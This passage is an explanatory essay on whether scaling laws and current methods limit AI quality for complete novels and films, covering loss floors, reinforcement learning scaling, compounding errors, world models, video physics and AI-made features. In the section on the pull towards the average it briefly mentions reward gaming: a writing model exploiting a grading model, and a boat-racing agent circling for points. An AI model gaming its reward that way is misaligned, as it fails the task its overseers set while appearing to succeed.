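The two sets of constants also disagree about the floor, E. With the original constants, the enlarged model would have an error of 1.806, already below the refit's floor of 1.817. Both fits describe the same family of experiments, but their values of E differ by more than the reduction in error from a hundredfold increase in compute. Besiroglu and colleagues give their E a standard error of only 0.03, but that figure assumes that the formula has the right shape. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different shape, which accounts for 99.8% of the variation in one large set of training runs, against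 99.5% for Hoffmann's. When several curves fit this well, the data are only weak evidence for the floor that any of them predicts.

### Why the floor is not a limit on quality

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A sentence that begins "She crossed the kitchen and opened the" could continue with "window", "fridge" or "letter". No reader, however intelligent, can be sure which word comes next, because the writer had a free choice.

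A model whose error was exactly E would give each continuation the same probability as people do, so nobody could statistically tell its writing from the human writing it had learned from. E therefore marks perfect imitation, which includes imitation of professional work. The model would also produce bad novels as often as people do, unless the prompt or further training steered it towards good ones.

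E also depends on the material. OpenAI reports errors below 0.8 for its recent models, less than half of either estimate of E in the table, but it measures them on its own code. Code is much more repetitive than ordinary prose, and companies divide text into tokens differently, so the numbers aren't comparable.

For full quality, the bigger problem is that the error is an average. Suppose a model writes a novel of 130,000 tokens and loses track of the plot at ten of them, where its error is 5 higher than it should be each time. An editor would send the manuscript back, but the lapses add only 50 to the total error and less than 0.0004 to the average, under a two-hundredth of the improvement from the hundredfold increase in compute. A model could come very close to E and still be unable to produce a whole work that needs no repair.

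### Smooth error, sudden abilities

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provides the most direct recent evidence about error and ability. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the average error of successive models on code they had not seen in training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make productive use of written reasoning. A later model scored about 0.76 and started to solve open problems in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to the later model, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

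Nobody predicted those abilities from the curve. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear that they would appear at those levels, and that he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, the range he expects next. Du (2024) found a similar pattern in smaller models tested on 12 sets of tasks. On some tasks, the models did no better than random guessing until their error fell below a certain threshold, while on others they improved steadily.

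A smooth improvement in short clips can look like a sudden improvement in whole films. If each of the 540 ten-second clips in a ninety-minute film independently has a 99% chance of being usable, the chance that all of them are is 0.4%. At 99.9% per clip it is 58%, and at 99.99% it is 95%. Over that range, a test of single clips would show almost no change, while complete films would go from nearly impossible to routine. This calculation is simplified, because real faults aren't independent and a program that recognises a bad clip can make another. It also ignores whether the story is any good. Still, it gives a reason not to judge how far off complete films are from either today's failed films or today's excellent clips.

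Abilities can also improve while the error stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their error on unseen data was roughly equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

In late 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their largest new models, and Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* predicted more disappointment. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's figures, its models' error changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then fell steeply, starting with GPT-5.3. The slowdown that sceptics noticed in 2024 was real but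 temporary.

It is less clear what ended the pause. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without separating the two. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks the figures confirm that basic training is still improving, but would like to see them plotted against compute instead of release dates. The current chart can't show whether the models followed a scaling law or whether better algorithms moved them onto a new one. Zvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits the test data are limited. These results make Hooker's statement that scaling laws are broken look doubtful, but don't rule it out.

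### Images and video

Models that remove noise also improve with size. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), William Peebles and Saining Xie trained transformers of four sizes to generate small photographs, each for 400,000 steps. They scored the results with FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so a lower score is better.

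| Parameters | FID |
|---|---|
| 33 million | 68 |
| 130 million | 43 |
| 458 million | 23 |
| 675 million | 19 |

These models are tiny by current standards, and the scores don't indicate a floor. In addition, FID measures individual pictures, so a film could score very well even if the heroine's coat changed colour in every scene.

Noise removal also has an irreducible error, for much the same reason as text. When a training clip is mostly noise, many different clips could have produced the same mixture, so the model's best prediction is an average of the possible directions, which usually differs from the true one. This floor comes from the noise that the trainers added. It doesn't limit how good the finished video can look, because the model generates the video in many small steps and the picture becomes more definite with each one.

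### Scaling reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling law, and this one does contain a ceiling on performance. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on it. Most of their experiments used a model with eight billion parameters, which practised on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems aside and regularly measured how often the model solved them, with 16 attempts at each. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

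pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^s)

The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, the model has made 91% of the gain at ten times the midpoint and 99% at a hundred times, so training beyond that adds very little. When fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one long run and extended to 100,000, the curve stayed close to the model's actual results.

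The ceiling depended on how the team trained the model. Calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the formula that turns successes and failures into adjustments also raised it considerably, whereas several other popular refinements only made the model approach the same ceiling faster. A larger model had a higher ceiling and, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes, matched the smaller one with a sixth of the compute. The ceiling of 0.52 was therefore real for the first version of the training, but it was not the limit of the method.

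Part of the flattening comes from the measure itself, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau is also hard to observe, because it usually appears only late in training, far beyond what most teams can afford. Over the range that teams reach, a formula without a ceiling fits about as well as one with a ceiling. In that formula, the pass rate rises with the logarithm of compute. Both formulas gave very reliable predictions up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable ones in coding and planning.

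This kind of training also needs a reliable way to judge each attempt. Developers mostly use it for mathematics and code, where, as Transformer explains, a program can check the answers. No program can judge a novel or a film this reliably, so progress in mathematics may not carry over to them.

### What the newer forms of scaling cost

A reasoning model can also improve without more training if it writes out a longer chain of steps before answering. Ord compares this method with additional reinforcement learning in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, about 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score from 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement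 learning would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

Reinforcement learning is inefficient because the model learns little from each attempt. In Khatri's experiments, an attempt could run to over 14,000 tokens and was graded only as right or wrong. A model that learns by predicting text gets a correction at every token. Ord estimates that text prediction provides more than ten thousand times as much information per unit of compute.

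Early reasoning models used so little reinforcement learning that a tenfold increase in it might have raised total training compute by only a tenth. But once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as the basic training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI appeared to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, and about five years of the world's electricity. He expected only one or two more affordable jumps after GPT-5.

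These are rough estimates. The millionfold figure multiplies two approximate exchange rates, one of which comes partly from experiments with board games. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply from a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls the data on reinforcement learning thin and says the training has probably become much more efficient since those charts were made. It also argues that an untrained model cannot do some tasks however long it reasons. Ord assumed that improvement in basic training had already stalled, but OpenAI's later figures suggest that it resumed within months.

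Longer reasoning has a different limit, because a company pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord notes that 30 times as many tokens per answer means 30 times the running cost, and that selling more answers doesn't help, because each one costs more. Epoch AI replies that the price of any given level of ability has been falling quickly. The cost might not matter much for a whole film. A chatbot company can't spend a thousand dollars on an answer, but a studio could easily spend that on a scene if the extra compute made it better.

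### Data, money and computing capacity

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Hoffmann's formula suggests that more text would then reduce the average error very little. At 300 trillion tokens, the data term would be 0.011 with the refitted constants and 0.031 with the original ones, and even an unlimited supply of text could reduce the error only by that amount. However, this calculation applies the formula far beyond the range of the experiments behind it, and assumes that the additional text is as good as the rest.

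The more serious shortage is of examples of particular skills. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in 2026 convinced that most economically valuable skills barely appear in existing data. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that he expects AI companies to spend more than 100 billion dollars collecting the missing data. Ho now sells such data, so he has a financial interest in the forecast, but his point about missing skills applies well to creative work. The internet has many finished novels and films but far fewer records of how an editor found the weak chapter or why a director cut a scene.

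First-person video of ordinary tasks is even scarcer. Developers need it to teach models how actions change the world, and Transformer describes start-ups paying people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

Compute is still growing quickly, but more slowly than it did. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The hundredfold increase in the worked example would take two and a half years at the earlier rate and five at the current one. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total installed capacity, which includes older chips, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the same increase would take just under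 four years. A company can increase the compute for a single model faster than this by giving it a larger share of its chips, but only until the model uses all of them.

Scaling is getting harder to pay for. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 (summarised in its *AI data centers*) that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. They can do so for years if they earn enough from AI, but they can't multiply their spending by a hundred.

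Training also competes with everyday use for computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Early in 2026 OpenAI scaled back its video generator, Sora, to free compute for its main services, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports. A video model could therefore stop improving because its owner has better uses for the chips, even if more chips would have improved it.

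### Does the mathematics show a ceiling?

The scaling laws show diminishing returns. As long as Hoffmann's formula holds, each halving of the avoidable error takes about 50 times as much compute as the last, and budgets cannot grow that fast for long. This is a cost ceiling, like the one New York's railways faced with piston engines. Better algorithms or cheaper chips would raise that ceiling.

The formula also implies a minimum prediction error, but researchers don't know its exact value, and OpenAI lists this uncertainty among the weaknesses of its own measure. A model that reached the minimum would imitate its training data perfectly, so the minimum can't be the barrier that the steam analogy requires. The ceilings in reinforcement learning are closer to such a barrier because they limit performance on real tasks, but Khatri and colleagues moved them with fairly small changes to the training.

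None of these formulas contains a term for the quality of a complete work, so they can't show whether larger versions of today's models will make a professional film. A sceptic who believes in a ceiling therefore needs a separate argument about what the models fail to learn.

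## Which arguments say that scale alone cannot reach full quality?

### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun has long argued that a model that builds its output step by step will go wrong if the output is long enough. Suppose each step has a chance ε of containing a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, as in the earlier calculation for a film of 540 clips, the chance that all n steps are right is

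(1 − ε)^n

If each shot in a 1,000-shot film has a 99% chance of being right, the whole film will be right about once in 23,000 attempts. For an even chance of a flawless film, the model could get no more than about one shot in 1,400 wrong. LeCun applied the formula to tokens. For an even chance of finishing a 130,000-token novel without a mistake, a model could make only one mistake in about 190,000 tokens. Scaling reduces the error rate ε but does not bring it to zero, so a long enough output will probably contain a mistake.

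The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error and that mistakes are never corrected. Human writers make mistakes, but they finish long books because they reread and revise.

Models can sometimes recover as well. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a transformer that generates taxi routes through Manhattan one turn at a time. They could read which intersection the model had registered as the taxi's position from its internal numbers. This position was sometimes wrong, but most of these errors did no harm because the wrong intersection usually allowed the same turns as the right one. The model also used the taxi's recent positions, which put it back on course. When the destinations were more than three times as far away as in training, only 8.5% of rides contained an illegal turn. However, the position signal became much weaker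 after 60 or more turns if the destination was still far off, which made illegal turns more likely. LeCun's formula therefore overstates the damage from a typical mistake, but it may understate how often mistakes happen late in a long work.

An outside program can also make repairs by checking each shot and remaking the bad ones. A film of n shots then takes about n / (1 − ε) attempts, so the number of attempts grows in proportion to length instead of exponentially. If 99% of shots are good, a 1,000-shot film takes about 1,010 attempts. If the program checked only complete films, it would have to make about 23 million shots. Even at one usable clip in twenty, the best rate in the Kalshi advertisement, the film would take about 20,000 attempts, which is expensive but possible. The amount of checking can grow faster than the film, since 1,000 shots make 499,500 pairs to compare for continuity.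 The program can avoid most of these comparisons by comparing each shot with a reference picture of each character and room.

This reply depends on a reliable checker. If the checker passes a share m of the bad shots and never rejects a good one, the share of bad shots in the finished film is εm / (1 − ε + εm). The table applies this formula to a film of 1,000 shots.

| Shots right at the first attempt | Bad shots that the checker misses | Attempts needed | Chance of a flawless film |
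|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | all (no checker) | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 1 in 10 | 1,009 | 36% |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1,010 | 90% |
| 50% | 1 in 100 | 1,980 | 0.005% |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | about 20,000 | 15% |

A worse model needs a much stricter checker because it produces many more bad shots. If half the shots are bad and the checker misses one in a hundred of them, about 1% of the shots in the film will be bad, the same as with a model that gets 99% of shots right and has no checker.

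Longer reasoning, like reinforcement learning, has good checkers mainly for mathematics and code. For that reason, Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, doubts that it will work as well on open-ended problems. A program can check whether a coat has changed colour between two shots much more easily than whether a scene is funny.

Retrying also helps only if the model doesn't fail at the same shot every time. Suppose it can reliably make 99% of the shots that scripts call for but always gets the other 1% wrong. The chance that a film of 1,000 shots needs none of the impossible ones is again 0.004%, however many attempts the program makes. A scriptwriter can sometimes change the script to avoid a shot, but this film would need about ten such changes.

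Accumulating error therefore increases the computation needed to make long works. It makes them impossible only if the model always fails at some necessary shots, or if no program can recognise the failures.

### Do models learn rules or surface patterns?

Models would fail in the same way every time if they learned only surface patterns (things that usually go together in the training examples) and not the rules behind them. Unlike a rule, a pattern may not work in a new situation. Any film or novel contains situations that no training example matches exactly, so sceptics conclude that more examples of the same kind will not be enough. Researchers have tested this in small artificial worlds where they know all the rules.

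Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a grid and flip the discs they trap. The model received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it and retrained the model. When tested on games it could not have seen, the model still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

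The team then trained a second network to read the state of each square from the first network's internal numbers. It misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% when it read an untrained model. When the researchers altered the internal numbers so that one disc changed colour, the first network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. The first network had therefore built a representation of the board and was using it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a simpler reading method also works if it labels the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven language models. With enough data, all seven predicted legal moves almost perfectly and learned very similar board features.

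The result depended on the training data. When Li and colleagues trained the same network on games from human championships, 5.17% of its preferred moves were illegal. If errors were independent, the model trained on random games would get through 60 moves without an illegal move 99.4% of the time, and the championship model only 4% of the time. The championship collection was much smaller, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Keyon Vafa of Harvard says in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that random games also include the bad moves that champions avoid, so they show everything the rules allow.

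The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024). In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions. A model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time and usually found the shortest way. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, only 69% of its routes were valid, and when they replaced 10%, fewer than a tenth were.

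A model trained on random walks did much better, still producing valid routes 97% of the time when the team overrode half its turns. But it failed a different test. Two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations, but the model accepted the same continuations for both only about half the time. The map the team drew from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others.

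Beckmann and colleagues later examined the inside of this second model and found an accurate map. They could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. The model made illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of long rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This weakens Vafa's conclusion that the model had not learned the map, but not the practical warning, because the model still made illegal turns in unfamiliar conditions.

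Making the model larger did not solve the problem. A version with much narrower layers kept 96.7% of its long rides legal, more than the large version. The training data made the biggest difference. The models trained on shortest routes had much poorer internal maps. Changing what the model was trained to predict helped too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. It scored 0.71 on a version of Vafa's continuation test, the highest score among the four training methods they compared.

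### Does generated video obey physics?

Video is harder because the world it shows has more rules than a board game, and nobody can list them all. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, simplified the problem by simulating coloured balls that roll at constant speed, collide or fall. They trained video transformers with 22 to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million of these videos. Each model received the first three frames of a new video and generated the rest, and a program measured the error in the balls' speed.

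Scaling worked very well when the balls' sizes and speeds were within the range used in training. On the simplest task, the largest of these models, trained on the most data, had an error of 0.012, almost as low as the 0.010 that came from the measuring program itself. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, and more data and larger models did not reliably help. As the data grew a hundredfold in two steps, a medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A still larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

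The mistakes looked like imitation of the nearest training example. Some models, trained only on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball turn round for no reason. Others, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 tests. Colour had the most influence on which example a model imitated, followed by size, speed and shape. Kang and colleagues suggest that this order may be why video models often fail to keep an object's shape constant.

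New combinations of familiar objects gave better results. The researchers chose four objects from eight types, giving 70 possible combinations, and kept ten for testing. When training covered six combinations, people judged 67% of the test videos physically implausible. This fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. A smaller model trained on all 60 did worse, with 24% judged implausible.

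Most films need this second ability more than the first. A woman dropping a glass in a kitchen is a new combination of familiar things, and the internet has plenty of videos of falling objects. Kang's largest model was also less than a tenth the size of the five-billion-parameter Wan model that *ViDecide* builds on. The experiment is good evidence that scaling these models does not make them learn physical laws from examples, but it is weaker evidence that a film-making model has to learn those laws.

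In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models on 66 filmed experiments, including a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Each model received the start of a film and generated the next five seconds. The researchers filmed every experiment twice and defined a score of 100% as the match between the two real takes. The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5%, and OpenAI's Sora scored 10%. Models that made more realistic-looking videos were no better at predicting the physics.

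Newer models soon did better. According to a copy of the test's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, Magi-1 scored 56% in April 2025 when given several frames of the real film. Given only a single picture, it scored 30.2%, while the best earlier model scored 22.8%. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) also describes recent models as much more capable than those in the original test.

Flaws in the test may have caused some of the early failures. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 of the 198 descriptions given to the models were unclear. One omitted the speed of a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck, so a model that let the ball stop early had not clearly made a mistake. Better descriptions improved the results of five of the six newer models tested. Together with other corrections, they changed the ranking considerably.

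The newest results are less encouraging about mechanics. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) had six models make ten-second clips from 600 descriptions. Programs measured the objects' positions, sizes and speeds and checked them against physical laws. The table gives four of the models' scores, out of 100, for clips made from text alone.

| Model | Following the description | Mechanics and conservation laws |
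|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 24.8 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 20.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 25.3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 30.0 |

Wan2.2 is newer than Wan2.1 and follows descriptions better, but it scores lower on mechanics. Seedance 2.5 has the highest scores in both columns, but its lead in mechanics is small. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, so a score of 30 does not mean that 30% of the clips were right. In *VideoPhy2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2026) also found that models broke conservation laws more often than other physical rules. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models learn regularities that usually agree with physics but do not enforce physical laws.

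None of the commercial tests isolates scale, because companies change the data, the design and the size of their models at the same time. Viewers do not calculate momentum, and most of those in Runway's study could not tell its clips from real footage. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) also report in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that Google's Veo 3 can solve a broad variety of visual tasks it was not specifically trained for.

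If the argument from surface patterns is right, scale alone cannot bring a physics simulator to full quality when it has to handle situations unlike its training data. Reaching full quality in films would be expensive, because developers would have to collect training data varied enough to cover what scripts require. An action film with unusual stunts would be harder to generate than a conversation in a kitchen.

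### A pull towards the average

A film could obey every law of physics and still be dull. Models learn to predict what usually comes next, so their most probable output is conventional. To get better answers, companies add training in which people rate them, but this can make the answers more alike. The usual form of this training aims at

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is an answer's rating and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose a story has a familiar ending with a probability of 60% and an unusual one with 40%, and people rate the familiar ending one point higher. If β is 0.25, the familiar ending's probability rises to 99%. A slight preference among the raters has almost eliminated the alternative.

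Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Models trained on human preferences gave less varied answers than models trained only on worked examples, although they coped better with unfamiliar requests. The training pulls models towards whatever the raters like, which is not necessarily the average. If the raters had preferred the unusual ending, the models would have favoured it, and a reader of many stories would still have noticed the sameness.

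More compute does not fix poor writing without a way to recognise good writing. A person needs six or seven hours to read a novel, so grading a thousand attempts would take about 6,500 hours. Developers can train another model to imitate human graders, but the writing model may then learn to exploit the grading model's weaknesses. Transformer describes an early case at OpenAI, in which programs trained on a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

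Blind comparisons of short prose suggest that the problem is easier to solve than the argument implies. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked graduates of creative-writing programmes and several AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and values below 1 favour the human writing.

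The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The odds ratio for quality rose to 1.87, so the experts now preferred the AI passages, and their preference was even stronger for style. Ordinary readers' preferences also shifted toward the AI passages. Training the model and generating the passages typically cost $81 per author.

An added training stage had removed much of the conventional style without a new architecture or learning principle. For short prose, then, the pull towards the average delayed progress but set no permanent limit. However, 450 words is less than half a percent of a full-length novel, and the models were imitating authors who had already found a style. The experiment did not test whether a model can construct a plot or recognise that its middle chapters are boring. If the argument holds, the cost will be high for complete novels and films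 as long as human judgement remains the only reliable check.

### Learning from too many examples

People learn from far fewer examples than models do and keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Sutskever says that today's models generalise much worse than people. Sutton objects that language models learn from what people have written rather than from the consequences of their own actions. LeCun thinks a system that learned by observing the world and acting in it could learn more efficiently.

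Someone who read 250 words a minute for three hours a day would get through about 330 million words in twenty years. Olmo 3's main training used 5.5 trillion tokens, over ten thousand times as much. The gap in driving is even larger. A reporter for Transformer had to complete 50 hours of supervised practice, or about 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour, before qualifying for a licence in Florida. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still sometimes drive in circles.

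This matters for full quality only if some necessary skill has too few examples and developers can't produce more. Editing may be such a skill, since records of how editors work are scarce. A person might learn a good deal from ten such records, while a model might need a hundred thousand.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair. A learner driver has already spent about sixteen years watching objects move, with a brain that evolution has adapted to the task. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what is relevant in the human world. The large cost of a model's inefficient learning is also mostly fixed, because a company can copy the trained model as often as it likes, whereas every human editor has to learn the job separately.

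Fixed parameters also limit a model less than they seem to, because it can use information supplied with a request. DeepSeek-V4 can take in a million tokens, enough for a novel of 130,000 tokens, several earlier drafts and an editor's comments. Video needs many more tokens. At Wan's rate of 75,600 tokens for five seconds, a million tokens would hold just over a minute, and a ninety-minute film would need about 82 million. A film-making system would have to work from summaries and reference pictures, and might miss details that the summaries left out. The model also keeps nothing it learned during a project unless someone stores the notes or trains it again. Retraining need not be expensive, as the 81 dollars per author shows.

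Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs makes the stronger claim that a language model with fixed parameters can recombine what it has learned but cannot produce truly new ideas. His company reports that its hybrid system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. In 2026 Transformer's reporter and editor gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got designs that they thought looked similar. This is weak evidence either way, since scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades. Language models have also solved open problems in mathematics, which is much better evidence against Cao's claim because no training text contained the solutions. That success may not extend to novels, which are much harder to check than proofs.

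LeCun predicts a hard ceiling for general intelligence, not for the quality of finished works. The evidence on learning efficiency suggests only that reaching full quality in finished works would be expensive, and would take longer where developers still have to collect the examples. A model that needs ten thousand lifetimes of reading could still write a competent novel if that much text exists and someone can afford the training.

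## How close do current methods come to full quality?

A feature film is a harder test of full quality than a clip or a short story, because its pictures, voices, music and plot must stay consistent for at least 90 minutes. By December 2026, several teams had released feature-length films in which AI made every image. People still did much of the writing, choosing and correcting, so none of these films would count as full quality, however good they looked.

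### A bet on early 2028

The blogger Scott Alexander turned the test into a question on the prediction site Manifold, where people bet play money on whether an AI system will exist by early 2028 that can turn a single request, such as "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover", into a complete, high-quality film. The film has to be more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film, but it doesn't have to pass for one completely as long as it is "pretty good". The AI can be a private system if someone confirms that it exists. The question sets a higher standard for spectacle than full quality does, since a competent low-budget drama is also professional work, but its standard for finish may be lower, because "pretty good" allows faults that a paying client would send back.

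Several models working together would probably count. Traders on Manifold discussed an agent that writes a script, generates the scenes and edits them, and one said it would qualify if the user supplied only a single prompt. The market could therefore resolve yes with today's kinds of model and added tools, without a new method.

The price of a yes, which traders read as a probability, fell from about 40% in February 2025 to 26% in April 2026. Video models improved throughout that time, but the deadline came closer and one of the leading companies left the business.

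That company was OpenAI, whose head, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 March 2026 that it would wind down the products that used its video models. According to a Wall Street Journal passage that a trader copied to the market's page, these were the Sora app, the developer version and the video feature planned for or offered in ChatGPT. The reported reason was to free computing power for OpenAI's main services. Traders suggested other reasons: the app lost money, it carried legal risks, and Google's Veo had overtaken it, with ByteDance's Seedance close behind. One trader thought OpenAI must have concluded that long, coherent videos were out of reach, but another pointed out that the company had not announced an end to its video research.

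The company that closed Sora could have done so because it could earn more by using the same chips elsewhere, or because it believed video models could not get much better. The first explanation has better support.

An automated trader called Terminator2 bet on no, citing the closure. It put the chance of yes at 12 to 15% and argued that going from a good 60-second clip to a 120-minute film "is not a scaling problem", because a film also needs a developing story, characters who change, direction and acting.

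The forecasting company FutureSearch judged a yes "very unlikely" in mid-2026. It noted that video models still made clips of about 8 to 20 seconds and that existing AI feature films relied heavily on people to select and edit the material. It also expected companies to prefer selling tools to film-makers over building a system to replace them.

Clip length is the weakest of these reasons, because films consist of short shots. The shots in one AI-made feature, *Hell Grind*, averaged about six seconds. Getting hundreds of clips to match is the hard part. FutureSearch saw one plausible route to a yes, in which a language model writes and plans the film, directs separate models for video, voices and music, and assembles the results.

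### A film made mostly by language models

A hobbyist with a YouTube channel of AI music videos tried this route in July 2026. The hobbyist set out to make a feature-length version of *The House on the Borderland*, a horror novel of about 51,000 words by William Hope Hodgson, with language models doing most of the work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 coordinated the project, wrote the code and reviewed what the other models produced. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the detailed work, and Google's Veo 3.1 generated most of the video. The project used twelve models from five companies, including those for pictures, narration, music and checking.

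The finished film runs for 108 minutes and contains 849 clips, about 13% of the 6,358 the models generated. Its maker considers it a failure as a film, even though the models had plenty of help, including the roughly 400 lines of corrections the maker typically wrote after watching a cut.

Fable 5 could supervise hours of video generation, repair software faults and revise the storyboard unattended, but it was bad at estimating how long things take. Its first storyboard came to 49 minutes, for a book that takes five hours to read aloud, and GPT-5.6 Sol's review of the plan didn't flag the length. Fable 5 also kept fitting several actions and a conversation into eight-second shots.

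The video models also made mistakes. The novel's half-human swine creatures came out as ordinary pigs. Veo confused left and right, gave lines to the wrong character, dropped parts of an action and usually included things it was told to leave out. Fable 5 had trouble recognizing bad clips and then working out whether its own instructions or the video model had caused the problem.

The models also failed to work through long lists of corrections. They fixed the most common kinds of fault and then stopped, so on a third or fifth viewing the maker still found errors that were on the first list. Viewers noticed similar lapses in the finished film. Most scenes looked physically possible, but there was little continuity between shots, and characters admired a waterfall while facing away from it.

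The models made about 7.5 clips for each one used, but this average doesn't show that a shot that had failed once was much more likely to fail again. It could mean, for example, that half the shots worked at the first attempt and the other half took 14 attempts.

The maker expects developers to fix all these problems by the end of 2027, because problems that affect many users attract much effort and earlier ones have disappeared. This is plausible for the poor sense of time and the forgotten corrections, which also annoy people who use language models for software and office work. It is less certain for the swine creatures and mixed-up dialogue, because fewer customers need those fixed and OpenAI no longer competes to fix them. Even if the forecast is right, the fixes would arrive only just in time for Alexander's question.

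### Films made by people with AI

Higgsfield, a San Francisco company that sells film-making software built around other companies' video models, released two features in 2026. The first was *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy about four street thieves on their way to hell. Creative Bloq reports that 15 people in Kazakhstan made it in a claimed 14 days for about $500,000, of which $400,000 went on computing. The company showed it in Cannes during the festival in May. The A.V. Club established that the screening was a separate industry event, though some newspapers took it for a festival premiere.

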